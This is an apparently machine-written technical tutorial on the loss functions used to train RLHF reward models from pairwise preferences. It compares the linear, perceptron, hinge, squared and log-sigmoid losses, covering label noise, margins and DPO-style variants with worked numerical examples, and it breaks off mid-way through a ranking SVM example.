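# Hinge, squared-error and log-sigmoid losses for training reward models on pairwise preferences

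## Learning a reward score from pairwise choices

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y), which should be higher for responses that people would judge to be better. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that adjusts a language model towards responses that score well. Reward models are usually trained on records of people choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. A loss function measures how badly the model's current scores fit a recorded choice, and its derivative determines how strongly training corrects those scores.

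The log-sigmoid loss is the standard choice for training a reward model on pairwise preferences. The main alternatives are the max-margin hinge loss and mean squared error, though a newcomer might first try the plain difference between the two scores. The log-sigmoid is commonly justified by three claims, each partly right: the "max" in the hinge loss is non-differentiable and ignores the size of a margin, squared error is sensitive to scale and outliers, and the log-sigmoid suits relative preferences. How far each claim holds depends on what a reward model can learn from a pair of responses and on how developers use its scores.

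### Comparing instead of rating

Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers collect human preferences as a proxy, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A 2026 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a typical record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l make a preference pair.

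The rater could instead score each answer out of ten, but some raters are generous and others harsh, and one person's standard may drift over time. In a side-by-side comparison, the rater applies the same standard to both answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They chose this format mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

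In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people make fewer errors when they compare items than when they score them. They set seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each for 100 people, and randomly assigned each person to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by ordering them, and counted the errors in both versions. Direct comparisons contained fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, direct comparisons had an error rate of 17% and took a median of 84 seconds, against 46% and 305 seconds for numbers. The gain was much smaller when people assessed advertising taglines, a task that has no right answer and is closer to judging a chatbot's answers. The rate of disagreement there was 29% for comparisons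 and 31% for scores. A comparison also carries only one bit of information, far less than a score out of 100, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough, and advise measuring the noise on a few items first.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and pairwise choices can then be less reliable than absolute scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that irrelevant features favoured by the judging model flipped about 35% of its pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of its absolute scores. Some researchers collect ratings and make the pairs afterwards. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses, and the researchers converted the ratings into pairs to train reward models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*,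 list several such cases, in which the designer chose to form pairs from feedback that was not collected as pairs.

Reasonable annotators may also pick different answers, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and some reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The preference probability p is the share of judgements that favour the first of two responses. If eight raters in ten would pick the Ramaphosa answer, p is 0.8. Datasets rarely contain p itself. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) model each label as the answer of one person picked at random. With p at 0.8, two labels in ten would on average favour the Zuma answer, and the loss function has to handle those too.

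### What the scores are for

After training, the reward model scores responses that no person has judged. The simplest use is best-of-N selection, which means sampling N responses to a prompt, scoring each one and keeping the highest-scoring. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post and fine-tuned their language model on the highest-scoring one. The language model's win rate against the reference summaries rose from 45% to 63%, as judged by a second trained model.

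Reinforcement learning uses the scores more continuously. The language model, which this literature calls the policy π, generates responses, and the algorithm shifts probability towards those with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the language model before this stage, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy under this objective takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If β is 0.5 and one response scores 1 point more than another, its odds against the other are e², or about 7.4, times what they were under the reference model. Reinforcement learning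 therefore depends on the distances between scores, while best-of-N selection depends only on their order, so a loss function that gets the order right but the distances wrong can still result in a poor policy.

Both uses require many scores, which is one reason to score each response separately instead of using a model that reads two responses and picks the better one. Scoring 64 samples takes 64 passes through a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. *Think Before You Score* (2026) also reports that models that compare responses directly, especially small ones, often change their choice when the two responses swap places. Such models can still be slightly more accurate. Zhao and colleagues measured 73.2% agreement with human choices for a comparing model and 71.3% for a scoring one.

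### One pair through training

A reward model usually starts as a language model. In the common design that Lambert describes, developers add a small linear layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token of the text and outputs the score. Each preference pair goes through the network as two texts, the prompt with the preferred response and the prompt with the rejected one. Two scores come out, and their difference is the reward gap:

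Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The gap is positive when the model ranks the pair as the label does. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive gap; random guessing gives 50%.

Suppose that early in training the network gives the Ramaphosa answer 0.3 and the Zuma answer 0.8. The gap Δ, the preferred score minus the rejected score, is −0.5, so the order is wrong. The log-sigmoid loss, log(1 + e^(−Δ)), is 0.97 for this pair. Its derivative with respect to Δ is −0.62, so the loss falls as the gap rises. The derivative is therefore −0.62 with respect to the preferred score and +0.62 with respect to the rejected score. Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative, by the step size times the derivative's magnitude. If the scores could be adjusted directly, a step size of 0.1 would raise the preferred score to 0.36, lower the rejected score to 0.74 and bring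 the gap to −0.38.

In a real network both scores come out of the same weights θ. With step size η and slope ℓ′(Δ), the update is

θ ← θ − η · ℓ′(Δ) · [∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l)]

where ∇r is the direction in which a change of weights raises a score fastest. With a negative slope, a small step of this kind raises the gap. The two scores need not move by equal amounts, and when the responses resemble each other both may even drift the same way. The bracket has the same form for every loss written in Δ. The slope in front of it is what differs, so a comparison of these losses is largely a comparison of their slopes.

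### Adding a constant changes nothing

Add 10 to both scores in the example. They become 10.3 and 10.8, and the gap is still −0.5. More generally, let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = Δ

The shift does not change any loss that depends on the scores only through their difference Δ. Such a loss can teach the model which response is better and by how much, but not how good either one is. Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and normalise them to an average of zero. The shift does not affect either use of the scores. The best of N samples remains the best, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same, because all responses to a prompt gain the same amount.

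A hinge loss or a squared loss also has this property if it acts on Δ. Lee and colleagues use it with squared error. They study data in which each response has a numerical reward, made up of a part that depends on the response and a disturbance that depends only on the prompt. A model that fits these rewards one at a time has to absorb the disturbance, but the disturbance cancels if the model instead fits the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Absolute targets, rather than squaring, therefore tie a loss to a particular reward level. Lee and colleagues show that, for linear models, differencing removes the bias from the disturbance but may increase the variance of the estimate.

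The missing level also means that scores on different prompts can't be compared. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, not by its raw scores. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit. If one policy is better on a first prompt and another is better on a second, two people can agree on the better response to each prompt and still prefer different policies, because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their pairwise choices are identical, so no loss function can recover that disagreement from the choices.

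These losses depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles every score difference Δ, which changes the value of every loss but does not change pairwise accuracy.

### Ranking errors and their stand-ins

If the aim is to rank pairs as people do, the natural quantity to minimise is the 0–1 ranking error, which is 1 for a pair with a negative gap and 0 for a pair with a positive one. Its average over the data is one minus the pairwise accuracy, ignoring ties. Gradient descent cannot minimise this error because its slope is zero everywhere except at Δ = 0, where the error jumps and the slope is undefined. For example, raising the gap from −0.5 to −0.38 brings the pair closer to the correct order, but the error stays at 1. The update above is therefore zero for any pair with a nonzero gap. The error is also non-convex, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes optimising it as intractable,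 so other search methods do not solve the problem at scale.

Practical methods minimise a stand-in, or surrogate, which is a function of Δ that penalises wrongly ranked pairs and has a usable slope. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, find candidates by treating reward modelling as binary classification, as does *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). The label records which of the two responses won, Δ serves as the prediction, and decades of work on classifiers supply the losses. Tang and colleagues require the function to slope downwards at Δ = 0, so that training on a pair with equal scores starts in the right direction. The usual three all meet this condition:

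| Loss | Formula | Slope at Δ = −0.5 | Slope at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 error | 1 if Δ < 0, 0 if Δ > 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | max(0, 1 − Δ) | −1 | 0 |
| Squared, target 1 | (Δ − 1)² | −3 | +4 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | −0.62 | −0.05 |

On the wrongly ranked pair, all three losses push the score gap up, but by different amounts. At a gap of 3, where the ranking is already right, the hinge loss no longer changes it, the squared loss pushes it back down, and the log-sigmoid loss still pushes it up slightly.

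The training loss only stands in for the ranking error, so a low training loss does not by itself ensure a low ranking error. The classical guarantee is consistency, which means that driving the training loss to its minimum also drives the ranking error to its minimum. That result assumes the model can represent any function, and *Mind the Gap* notes that it gives no assurance for a restricted class of models, such as neural networks.

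### The same losses without a reward model

Much of the evidence on these losses comes from methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor for the prompt. The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in Δ. The first term is called the implicit reward. Tang and colleagues show that substituting it for r turns the log-sigmoid loss into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the hinge loss into SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) and the squared loss into IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). They also prove that exactly minimising each of these losses gives the same policy as training a reward model with the same loss and then optimising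 against it. Real training seldom reaches an exact minimum, and the SLiC-HF method of Zhao and colleagues differs from this form of SLiC. Its hinge acts on the policy's log-probabilities with no reference model, and a second term keeps the policy close to its starting point. A perfect IPO fit sets the gap between the two responses relative to the reference model, so the policy may still give the rejected response the higher probability, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that separate reward models tend to underfit when the labels for a pair are unanimous, which restrains the policy trained against them, and that DPO loses this restraint. A failure of DPO on such pairs may therefore be milder, or absent, in a reward model trained with the same loss.

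## Why the raw reward difference cannot be the loss

A reward model should score the preferred response above the rejected one, so maximising the difference between the two scores seems a natural way to train it. In *Why Log Sigmoid*, a thread on the forum of the online course provider DeepLearning.AI, the user cedricvidal asked about this in response to a video. The video gave the loss as log(σ(r_j − r_k)), where r_j is the score of the preferred completion and r_k the score of the other. Minimising that expression would push the preferred score down, and other users agreed that the slide lacked a minus sign.

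Someone later asked in the thread why the loss could not "simply be max(r_j - r_k), or maybe MSE". Aditya, another user, replied that the max registers only whether r_j exceeds r_k, not by how much. A third user, Malhar, objected that the result of a max operator does depend on how far r_j is ahead. Aditya agreed and argued instead that the max is non-differentiable, which can cause problems for gradient-based training.

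The notation causes part of the confusion. The maximum of a single number is that number, so "max(r_j − r_k)" is either an instruction to maximise the gap Δ or a function missing an argument, most likely zero. With the zero added, max(0, Δ) can reward positive gaps, and max(0, −Δ) can penalise negative ones. Aditya's first answer instead describes a count of correctly ordered pairs.

The table shows all four objectives for three pairs, written as losses so that lower is better. The model ranks one pair badly wrong (Δ = −2), one barely right (Δ = 0.1) and one right by a wide margin (Δ = 6). The log-sigmoid is included for comparison.

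| Objective | Loss | Loss at Δ = −2, 0.1, 6 | Slope at Δ = −2, 0.1, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: maximise Δ | −Δ | 2, −0.1, −6 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Clipped gain: maximise max(0, Δ) | −max(0, Δ) | 0, −0.1, −6 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Perceptron: minimise max(0, −Δ) | max(0, −Δ) | 2, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Error count | 1 if Δ < 0, 0 if Δ > 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | 2.13, 0.64, 0.002 | −0.88, −0.48, −0.002 |

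### Maximising the gap

The linear loss is smooth and depends on the size of the margin, but its slope is −1 everywhere. Training therefore pushes the settled pair, with a margin of 6, as hard as the misranked pair, with a margin of −2. The log-sigmoid loss pushes the misranked pair about 350 times harder than the settled one.

Pushing equally hard to widen every gap does harm because all pairs share the same network weights, so an update that helps one pair may hurt another. Suppose an update moves the three gaps from −2, 0.1 and 6 to −2.5, −0.4 and 8. The linear loss improves because the average gap rises from 1.37 to 1.70, but pairwise accuracy falls from two in three to one in three.

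The linear loss also has no minimum. Doubling every score in the original example doubles the average gap to 2.73, and doubling again takes it to 5.47, but the model still ranks the same pair wrongly. Any model with a positive average gap can lower its loss indefinitely by scaling up its scores, without reordering any pair. A later reply in the forum thread, which its writer got from ChatGPT, points out that maximising r_j − r_k would just keep increasing the reward for j, whereas the slope of the log-sigmoid tapers off once r_j is ahead. That is correct, but on pairs with unanimous labels the tapering only slows the growth of the gap.

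The linear loss meets the conditions of the consistency guarantee, which, in the version that Tang and colleagues quote, covers any convex, continuously differentiable loss with a negative slope at Δ = 0. But the guarantee describes the loss's global minimiser, and the linear loss has none unless something limits the scores.

In the DPO method of Rafailov and colleagues, the slope of the log-sigmoid weights each pair by how wrongly the implicit rewards order it. They also tried a version without that weight, which amounts to using the linear loss, and found that it can cause the language model to degenerate. They trained a policy and did not test separate reward models, but the constant slope behind the degeneration would be the same in both.

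### Clipping the gap at zero

The slope of max(0, Δ) is zero for exactly the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so maximising it does not correct them. In the table, the pair at Δ = −2 has a slope of zero, while the pairs at 0.1 and 6 both have a slope of one.

Disagreement between raters makes this worse. Suppose eight in ten raters prefer the Ramaphosa answer to the question about South Africa's president, but the model starts by scoring the Zuma answer 0.5 higher. Each label for Ramaphosa then has a reward difference of −0.5 and no effect, while each label for Zuma has a difference of +0.5 and increases it. Only the minority's labels change the model, so training moves it steadily further from the majority's preference. In general, the response that scores higher at the start of training tends to stay ahead.

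Minimising max(0, −Δ) corrects the misranked pair and leaves the other two alone, which looks much more sensible. This is the perceptron loss, named after an early learning algorithm for classifiers. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, define it for models that give each answer an energy, a number that is lower for better answers. Their loss is the energy of the correct answer minus the lowest energy of any answer. With two answers and energy equal to −r, that is

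−r(x, y_w) − min(−r(x, y_w), −r(x, y_l)) = max(0, −Δ)

They call it a "major deficiency" that nothing in the perceptron loss creates a gap between the correct answer and the others. A reward model that scores every response 0 has learned nothing, yet its loss is zero, the lowest possible value. A network can reach this state easily, for instance by shrinking the weights of its final layer. Even partial shrinking lowers the loss. Halving every score in the example cuts the average loss from 0.67 to 0.33, although the same pair is still wrong. The linear loss has the opposite problem, because inflating the scores lowers it.

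Despite this flaw, researchers have used the perceptron loss widely, including in handwriting recognition and part-of-speech tagging, as LeCun and colleagues note. In lecture slides, LeCun (2008) adds that it works "pretty well in practice", particularly if the form of the model rules out flat energies. The form of an ordinary reward model does not rule them out. Even without a complete collapse, the perceptron loss stops correcting a pair as soon as its gap is positive, so a small change in the weights could reverse a pair with a gap of 0.1. The hinge loss addresses both problems by penalizing any gap smaller than a positive margin.

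### Counting correct orderings

The error count is the only one of the four objectives that ignores the size of the margin. It treats gaps of 0.1 and 6 as equally good, and gaps of −0.01 and −2 as equally bad. Aditya's first answer is therefore right only about this objective.

This count is the 0–1 ranking error, which gradient descent cannot minimise. LeCun and colleagues attribute this to the step at Δ = 0, where the function is not differentiable. The flat stretches on either side, where the gradient is zero, matter more because Δ is almost never exactly 0.

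Speech recognition researchers addressed this problem in the 1990s with the minimum classification error loss, which LeCun and colleagues describe. It replaces the step with a sigmoid, σ(−Δ). The loss still roughly counts errors, but its slope is never zero. For the three pairs, the slopes are −0.10, −0.25 and −0.002. The pair at −2 gets less correction than the pair at 0.1 because the curve is levelling off at −2. The loss is therefore slow to correct pairs that the model confidently ranks against the label, which is a drawback when the model is wrong but useful when the annotator made the mistake.

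### Why a kink does not stop training

Aditya's second answer, that the max is not differentiable, is true of the clipped gain and the perceptron loss. Both have a kink at Δ = 0, where the slope jumps between 0 and −1. But the linear loss also fails, even though it has no kink.

Gradient methods handle kinks with subgradients. For a convex function, a subgradient at a point is the slope of any straight line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. Away from a kink, the only such line is the tangent. At the kink of the perceptron loss, every slope from −1 to 0 is a subgradient. The software uses one of these values, usually chosen by a fixed rule, and training continues.

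Neural networks are routinely trained with the same kink, because the ReLU, a common building block, computes max(0, z). A single network may contain millions of ReLUs. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions (2018)* proves that, under standard conditions, any point on which training settles is stationary for a broad class of functions that includes networks built from ReLUs. Stationary means that zero is among the generalised slopes at that point. Earlier theory did not cover even simple examples such as (1 − max(x, 0))².

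However, a stationary point can be a bad solution. The model that scores every response 0 is a stationary point of the perceptron loss, so the method may converge as guaranteed and still produce a useless reward model.

In theory, the slope that the software picks at a ReLU's kink should make a negligible difference, but Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, found that it considerably changed the computed gradients in about half of cases at 32-bit precision. With limited precision, values are exactly zero more often than the theory allows for. A slope of 0 seemed to work best with plain gradient descent, and common techniques such as batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser reduced the effect. These results concern the many kinks inside a network. A loss on Δ adds just one per pair, which matters only if the two scores tie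 exactly.

Such a tie does matter if a reward model starts with its final layer at zero. Every gap is then zero, and a perceptron loss that uses slope 0 at the kink never updates the model. Using slope −1 instead would get training started, but the slope would still become zero for each pair once its gap turned positive. The behavior of these four objectives therefore depends far less on differentiability than on where the slope is zero and whether the loss has a useful minimum. The kink of the hinge loss does have one real consequence, which is its effect on how the loss treats pairs that annotators disagree about.

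### The linear loss with limited scores

Bounding the score gaps gives the linear loss a minimum, and for a pair considered on its own, the gap at that minimum has the right sign. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, study this loss for binary classification in the form 1 − Δ, where the constant has no effect on training. They call it the "unhinged" loss because it is the hinge loss without the clamp at zero. They show that if each gap must lie between −B and B, the best gap for such a pair is B when more than half of the labels favour the first response and −B when fewer than half do.

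A penalty on large scores also works. Suppose that each response has its own freely adjustable score r_i and that training adds (λ/2)r_i² for each of them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r_i = (wins of response i − losses of response i) / λ

The linear loss with this penalty scores each response by its net wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) discusses the regularised log-sigmoid, which instead ranks responses by their average win rate. The two rankings agree if every pair of responses has the same number of comparisons, but otherwise they can differ badly. A response with 60 wins in 100 comparisons has 20 net wins, and one with 9 wins in 10 has 8, so the linear loss puts the weaker response first because it was compared more often. A hard limit on the scores does not solve this, because both responses have more wins than losses and so both rise to the limit and tie.

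### Labels flipped at random

The main attraction of the linear loss is its behaviour when some labels are simply wrong. Under symmetric label noise, each label flips with the same probability ρ, below one half, whatever the pair. A loss ℓ then has the expected value

(1 − ρ) · ℓ(Δ) + ρ · ℓ(−Δ)

If a fraction ρ of the labels is flipped, the expected linear loss is −(1 − 2ρ)Δ. With 20% flipped, this is 0.6 times the original loss. Scaling a loss by a positive constant does not change where its minimum is, so a model with bounded scores has the same best solution as before. With the quadratic penalty, the best scores are all 0.6 times their former values, so their order stays the same.

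The same argument works for any symmetric loss, meaning one where ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is constant. The sigmoid loss and the error count are symmetric. The perceptron loss isn't, because its sum is |Δ|, and neither is the log-sigmoid. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the linear loss is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaling and shifts. A symmetric loss is a constant minus its mirror image, so a convex one is also concave and must therefore be a straight line.

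This protection holds for expected losses, but real datasets are finite. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if a model's linear loss exceeds the minimum by some amount on noisy data, it exceeds the minimum on clean data by 1/(1 − 2ρ) times that amount, where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, the factor is five, so a developer would need many more labels to reach the same accuracy.

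Other losses may not need this protection against noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if a model can represent any function, every loss that is consistent in the classical sense is robust to symmetric noise. Random flips bring a preference probability closer to one half without crossing it, so a model that can fit each pair separately still gets the order right. Noise can cause errors when a restricted model has to fit some pairs worse to fit others better. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio (2010) that any amount of symmetric noise can leave a linear model no better than random guessing when it is trained with any of a large family of convex losses, including the log-sigmoid.

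Van Rooyen and colleagues tested the hinge loss and the linear loss on the artificial dataset from that proof. With 40% of labels flipped, the hinge loss misclassified 42% of test cases on average, while the linear loss misclassified none. The linear loss did not always do better on standard datasets. On one of them, its error was 19% whether 0%, 10% or 20% of labels were flipped, while the error of the hinge loss rose from 5% to 21%.

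Results for reward models show a similar pattern. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* took 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, labeled the larger digit in each pair as the better "response", flipped some of the labels, and trained small networks on the result. The table gives the accuracy on unflipped test pairs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
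|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Linear | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The linear loss lost the least accuracy as noise increased, but it overtook the log-sigmoid only once a fifth of the labels were wrong. The sigmoid loss beat both at every noise level. According to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026), the two symmetric losses resist noise differently. The sigmoid loss reduces the influence of examples that the model gets wrong, since their labels are more likely to be false. The linear loss maintains the influence of examples that the model gets right. This constant push on pairs the model already ranks correctly also makes the linear loss wasteful on clean data.

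The researchers who ran the digit experiment kept the sigmoid loss and the similar ramp loss for their tests on language models, but dropped the linear loss. They trained Llama-3.2 3B directly on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 60.7% against reference responses, compared with 55.5% for DPO. With no flips, the figures were 63.3% and 60.3%. However, the sigmoid loss is non-convex and somewhat harder to train with. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) calls the symmetric condition "overly strict" and notes that losses which satisfy it are challenging to optimise.

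Symmetric noise is also an idealized description of annotators' mistakes. *On Symmetric Losses* acknowledges that people are more likely to mislabel two similar responses than two very different ones, which violates the assumption of a single flip rate. A bias toward long answers doesn't flip labels at random either, because it always favors the longer response.

Minority labels may also reflect real disagreement rather than noise. If eight raters in ten prefer one answer, the linear loss with bounded gaps erases the other two raters' disagreement, because preference probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to a gap of B. *On Symmetric Losses* notes that no symmetric loss can recover these probabilities, so a reward model trained with one may put answers in the right order but with the wrong distances between their scores. The order could be enough for best-of-N selection, but reinforcement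 learning depends on the distances.

### What the log-sigmoid adds to the linear loss

Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that takes no account of the label. For the log-sigmoid on a pair, the split is

log(1 + e^(−Δ)) = −Δ/2 + log(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2))

The first term is half the linear loss. The second is the same for Δ and −Δ, so it does not depend on which response won, and it grows with the size of the gap. Its slope is zero at Δ = 0, so a new reward model with nearly equal scores trains almost exactly as it would under the linear term alone, with a slope of about −0.5 on every pair. At Δ = 6 the second term has a slope of +0.498, which cancels nearly all of the linear term's −0.5. At Δ = −2 its slope is −0.38, which strengthens the push to correct the ranking.

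Because of the brake, the log-sigmoid loss also lacks the linear loss's immunity to random flips. Flipped labels scale the linear term by 1 − 2ρ but leave the brake unchanged, so the best gap for each pair shrinks. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that a strong enough penalty on the model's weights restores much of this immunity for linear models with bounded inputs. The penalty keeps all gaps close to zero, where the log-sigmoid loss is nearly linear, so its solution approaches that of the linear loss. The hinge loss with margin 1 is exactly linear for every gap below 1, so under a strong enough penalty it has the same solution as the linear loss.

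## The hinge loss: asking for a fixed margin

The hinge loss repairs the perceptron loss by moving its corner from a gap of zero to a positive margin m:

hinge loss = max(0, m − Δ)

The loss on a pair is now zero only if the preferred response scores at least m higher than the other. A reward model that scores every response 0 therefore has a loss of m on every pair instead of zero. The slope of the loss is −1 when the gap between the two scores is below m and 0 when it is above m.

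With m = 1, the three pairs from the earlier table, with gaps of −2, 0.1 and 6, have losses of 3, 0.9 and 0. The perceptron loss did not push the gap of 0.1 up, but the hinge loss pushes it up as hard as the misranked pair's gap. Halving every score still lowers the average loss, from 1.30 to 0.98, because the misranked pair's loss falls from 3 to 2. Once the scores are a sixth of their original size, the gap of 6 has fallen to 1, and shrinking them further raises the average loss.

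The margin also lets the average loss bound the ranking error. Every misranked pair has a loss of at least m, so the share of misranked pairs cannot exceed the average loss divided by m. If m is 1 and the average loss is 0.05, the model misranks at most 5% of the pairs. The perceptron loss gives no such bound, since a pair with a gap of −0.001 has a loss of only 0.001. *Mind the Gap* extends the inequality to other losses shifted by a margin and adds a term for models that cannot reach the margin on every pair.

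PyTorch provides the hinge loss under the name MarginRankingLoss. The lecture notes *Loss Functions (cont.) and Loss Functions for Energy Based Models* give its formula as max(0, −y(x₁ − x₂) + margin), where y is 1 if x₁ should be the larger score and −1 if x₂ should be. The default margin is 0, which makes it the perceptron loss, so a developer who wants a hinge loss has to set the margin explicitly.

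### Which pairs still teach the model

A new reward model gives most pairs a gap near zero, so at first the loss has a slope of −1 for these pairs, as the linear loss does. A pair stops contributing to the gradient once its gap passes m. When 90% of pairs have passed m, a batch of 64 contains about six that still change the weights. Some of these are hard comparisons the model hasn't learned yet, while others have responses that barely differ, or a wrong label. A pair can start contributing again if an update for another pair lowers its gap below m.

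The stopping point lets training concentrate on unresolved pairs and limits the growth of the scores. Tang and colleagues note that when a model can rank every pair correctly, the hinge loss finds the separation with the widest margin, while the log-sigmoid loss finds a similar ordering but keeps enlarging the gaps. The hinge loss's bounded slope also limits the influence of mislabelled pairs. A mislabelled pair with a gap of −20 pushes the scores no harder than a pair with a gap of 0.9, although it keeps pushing for as long as the model's ranking contradicts the label.

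The effect of pairs dropping out is easiest to follow with a linear score, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features of the response and w is a list of weights. If d is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, the reward gap is w · d. Each update for a pair inside the margin adds a multiple of d to w, so if training starts from zero weights, the trained weights are a weighted sum of the pairs' feature differences.

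Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, makes old contributions fade. At the minimum, only pairs with gaps of m or less, called support vectors, remain in the sum and determine the weights. In *Links between Perceptrons, MLPs and SVMs*, Collobert and Bengio (2004) calculate that with 10,000 examples and typical settings for the learning rate and weight decay, gradient descent needs at least 1,000 passes through the data for old contributions to fade. Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes, so the final weights also include contributions from pairs that cleared the margin early on.

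### The units of the margin

A margin of 1 has no meaning until something fixes the scale of the scores. Multiplying both the scores and the margin by 10 gives

max(0, 10m − 10Δ) = 10 · max(0, m − Δ)

The loss is ten times as large, but the ranking is the same. So m = 1 and m = 10 describe the same problem if a network can rescale its scores freely. *Mind the Gap* similarly notes that if a model can rank every pair in a finite dataset correctly, it can meet any margin by scaling up its outputs.

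A penalty on the weights changes this. For a linear score, suppose training minimises the average of max(0, m − w · d) plus (μ/2)‖w‖², where μ is the strength of the weight decay and ‖w‖ is the length, or norm, of the weight vector. Writing w = m · v and dividing everything by m leaves the average of

max(0, 1 − v · d)

plus (μm/2)‖v‖². Raising the margin from 1 to 10 thus has the same effect on the ranking as keeping it at 1 and multiplying the weight decay by 10. Only the product μm matters, so a developer who tunes both is tuning one setting twice. A hard limit on the norm has a similar effect, because the ranking then depends on the ratio of the margin to the limit.

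Early stopping can replace the penalty. Collobert and Bengio removed weight decay and studied the geometric margin, which for m = 1 they define as 2/‖w‖, the width of the empty band between two classes. They proved a lower bound on this width that falls as the learning rate or the number of updates rises, since either lets the weights grow further. In a two-dimensional illustration with a few mislabelled points near the boundary, the solution after one pass was robust to those points and had a wider margin than the solutions after 10 and 100 passes.

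In a short training run, the margin has to suit the gaps the network can reach. If the gaps never exceed 2, a margin of 10 keeps every pair on the sloping part of the loss, so the hinge loss behaves exactly like the linear loss and keeps needlessly widening the gaps of settled pairs. With a margin of 0.001, training stops almost as early as it does with the perceptron loss.

The margin also affects later reinforcement learning. Multiplying the margin and the scores by 10 leaves best-of-N selection unchanged, but it raises the reward's influence relative to the KL penalty. The developer has to multiply the penalty's coefficient β by 10 to get the same policy.

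### The ranking support vector machine

With a linear score and a penalty on the norm, the hinge loss becomes the ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM). Its usual form is a constrained problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢ

subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every pair i

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which pair i falls short of a gap of 1, and C sets how heavily the objective penalizes that shortfall. For any given weights, the smallest slack that satisfies the constraints is max(0, 1 − w · dᵢ). Substituting it into the objective gives C times the sum of the hinge losses, plus a norm penalty. An ordinary SVM also learns a constant offset, but here a constant added to both responses' scores cancels in their difference.

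Suppose annotators grade each response for accuracy and clarity, and the data contain three preference pairs. For each pair, the table shows how far the preferred response leads on each feature and the gaps that two candidate weight vectors produce.

| Pair | Accuracy | Clarity | Gap with w = (0.8, 0.6) | Gap with w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | +3 | +2 | 3.6 | 5 |

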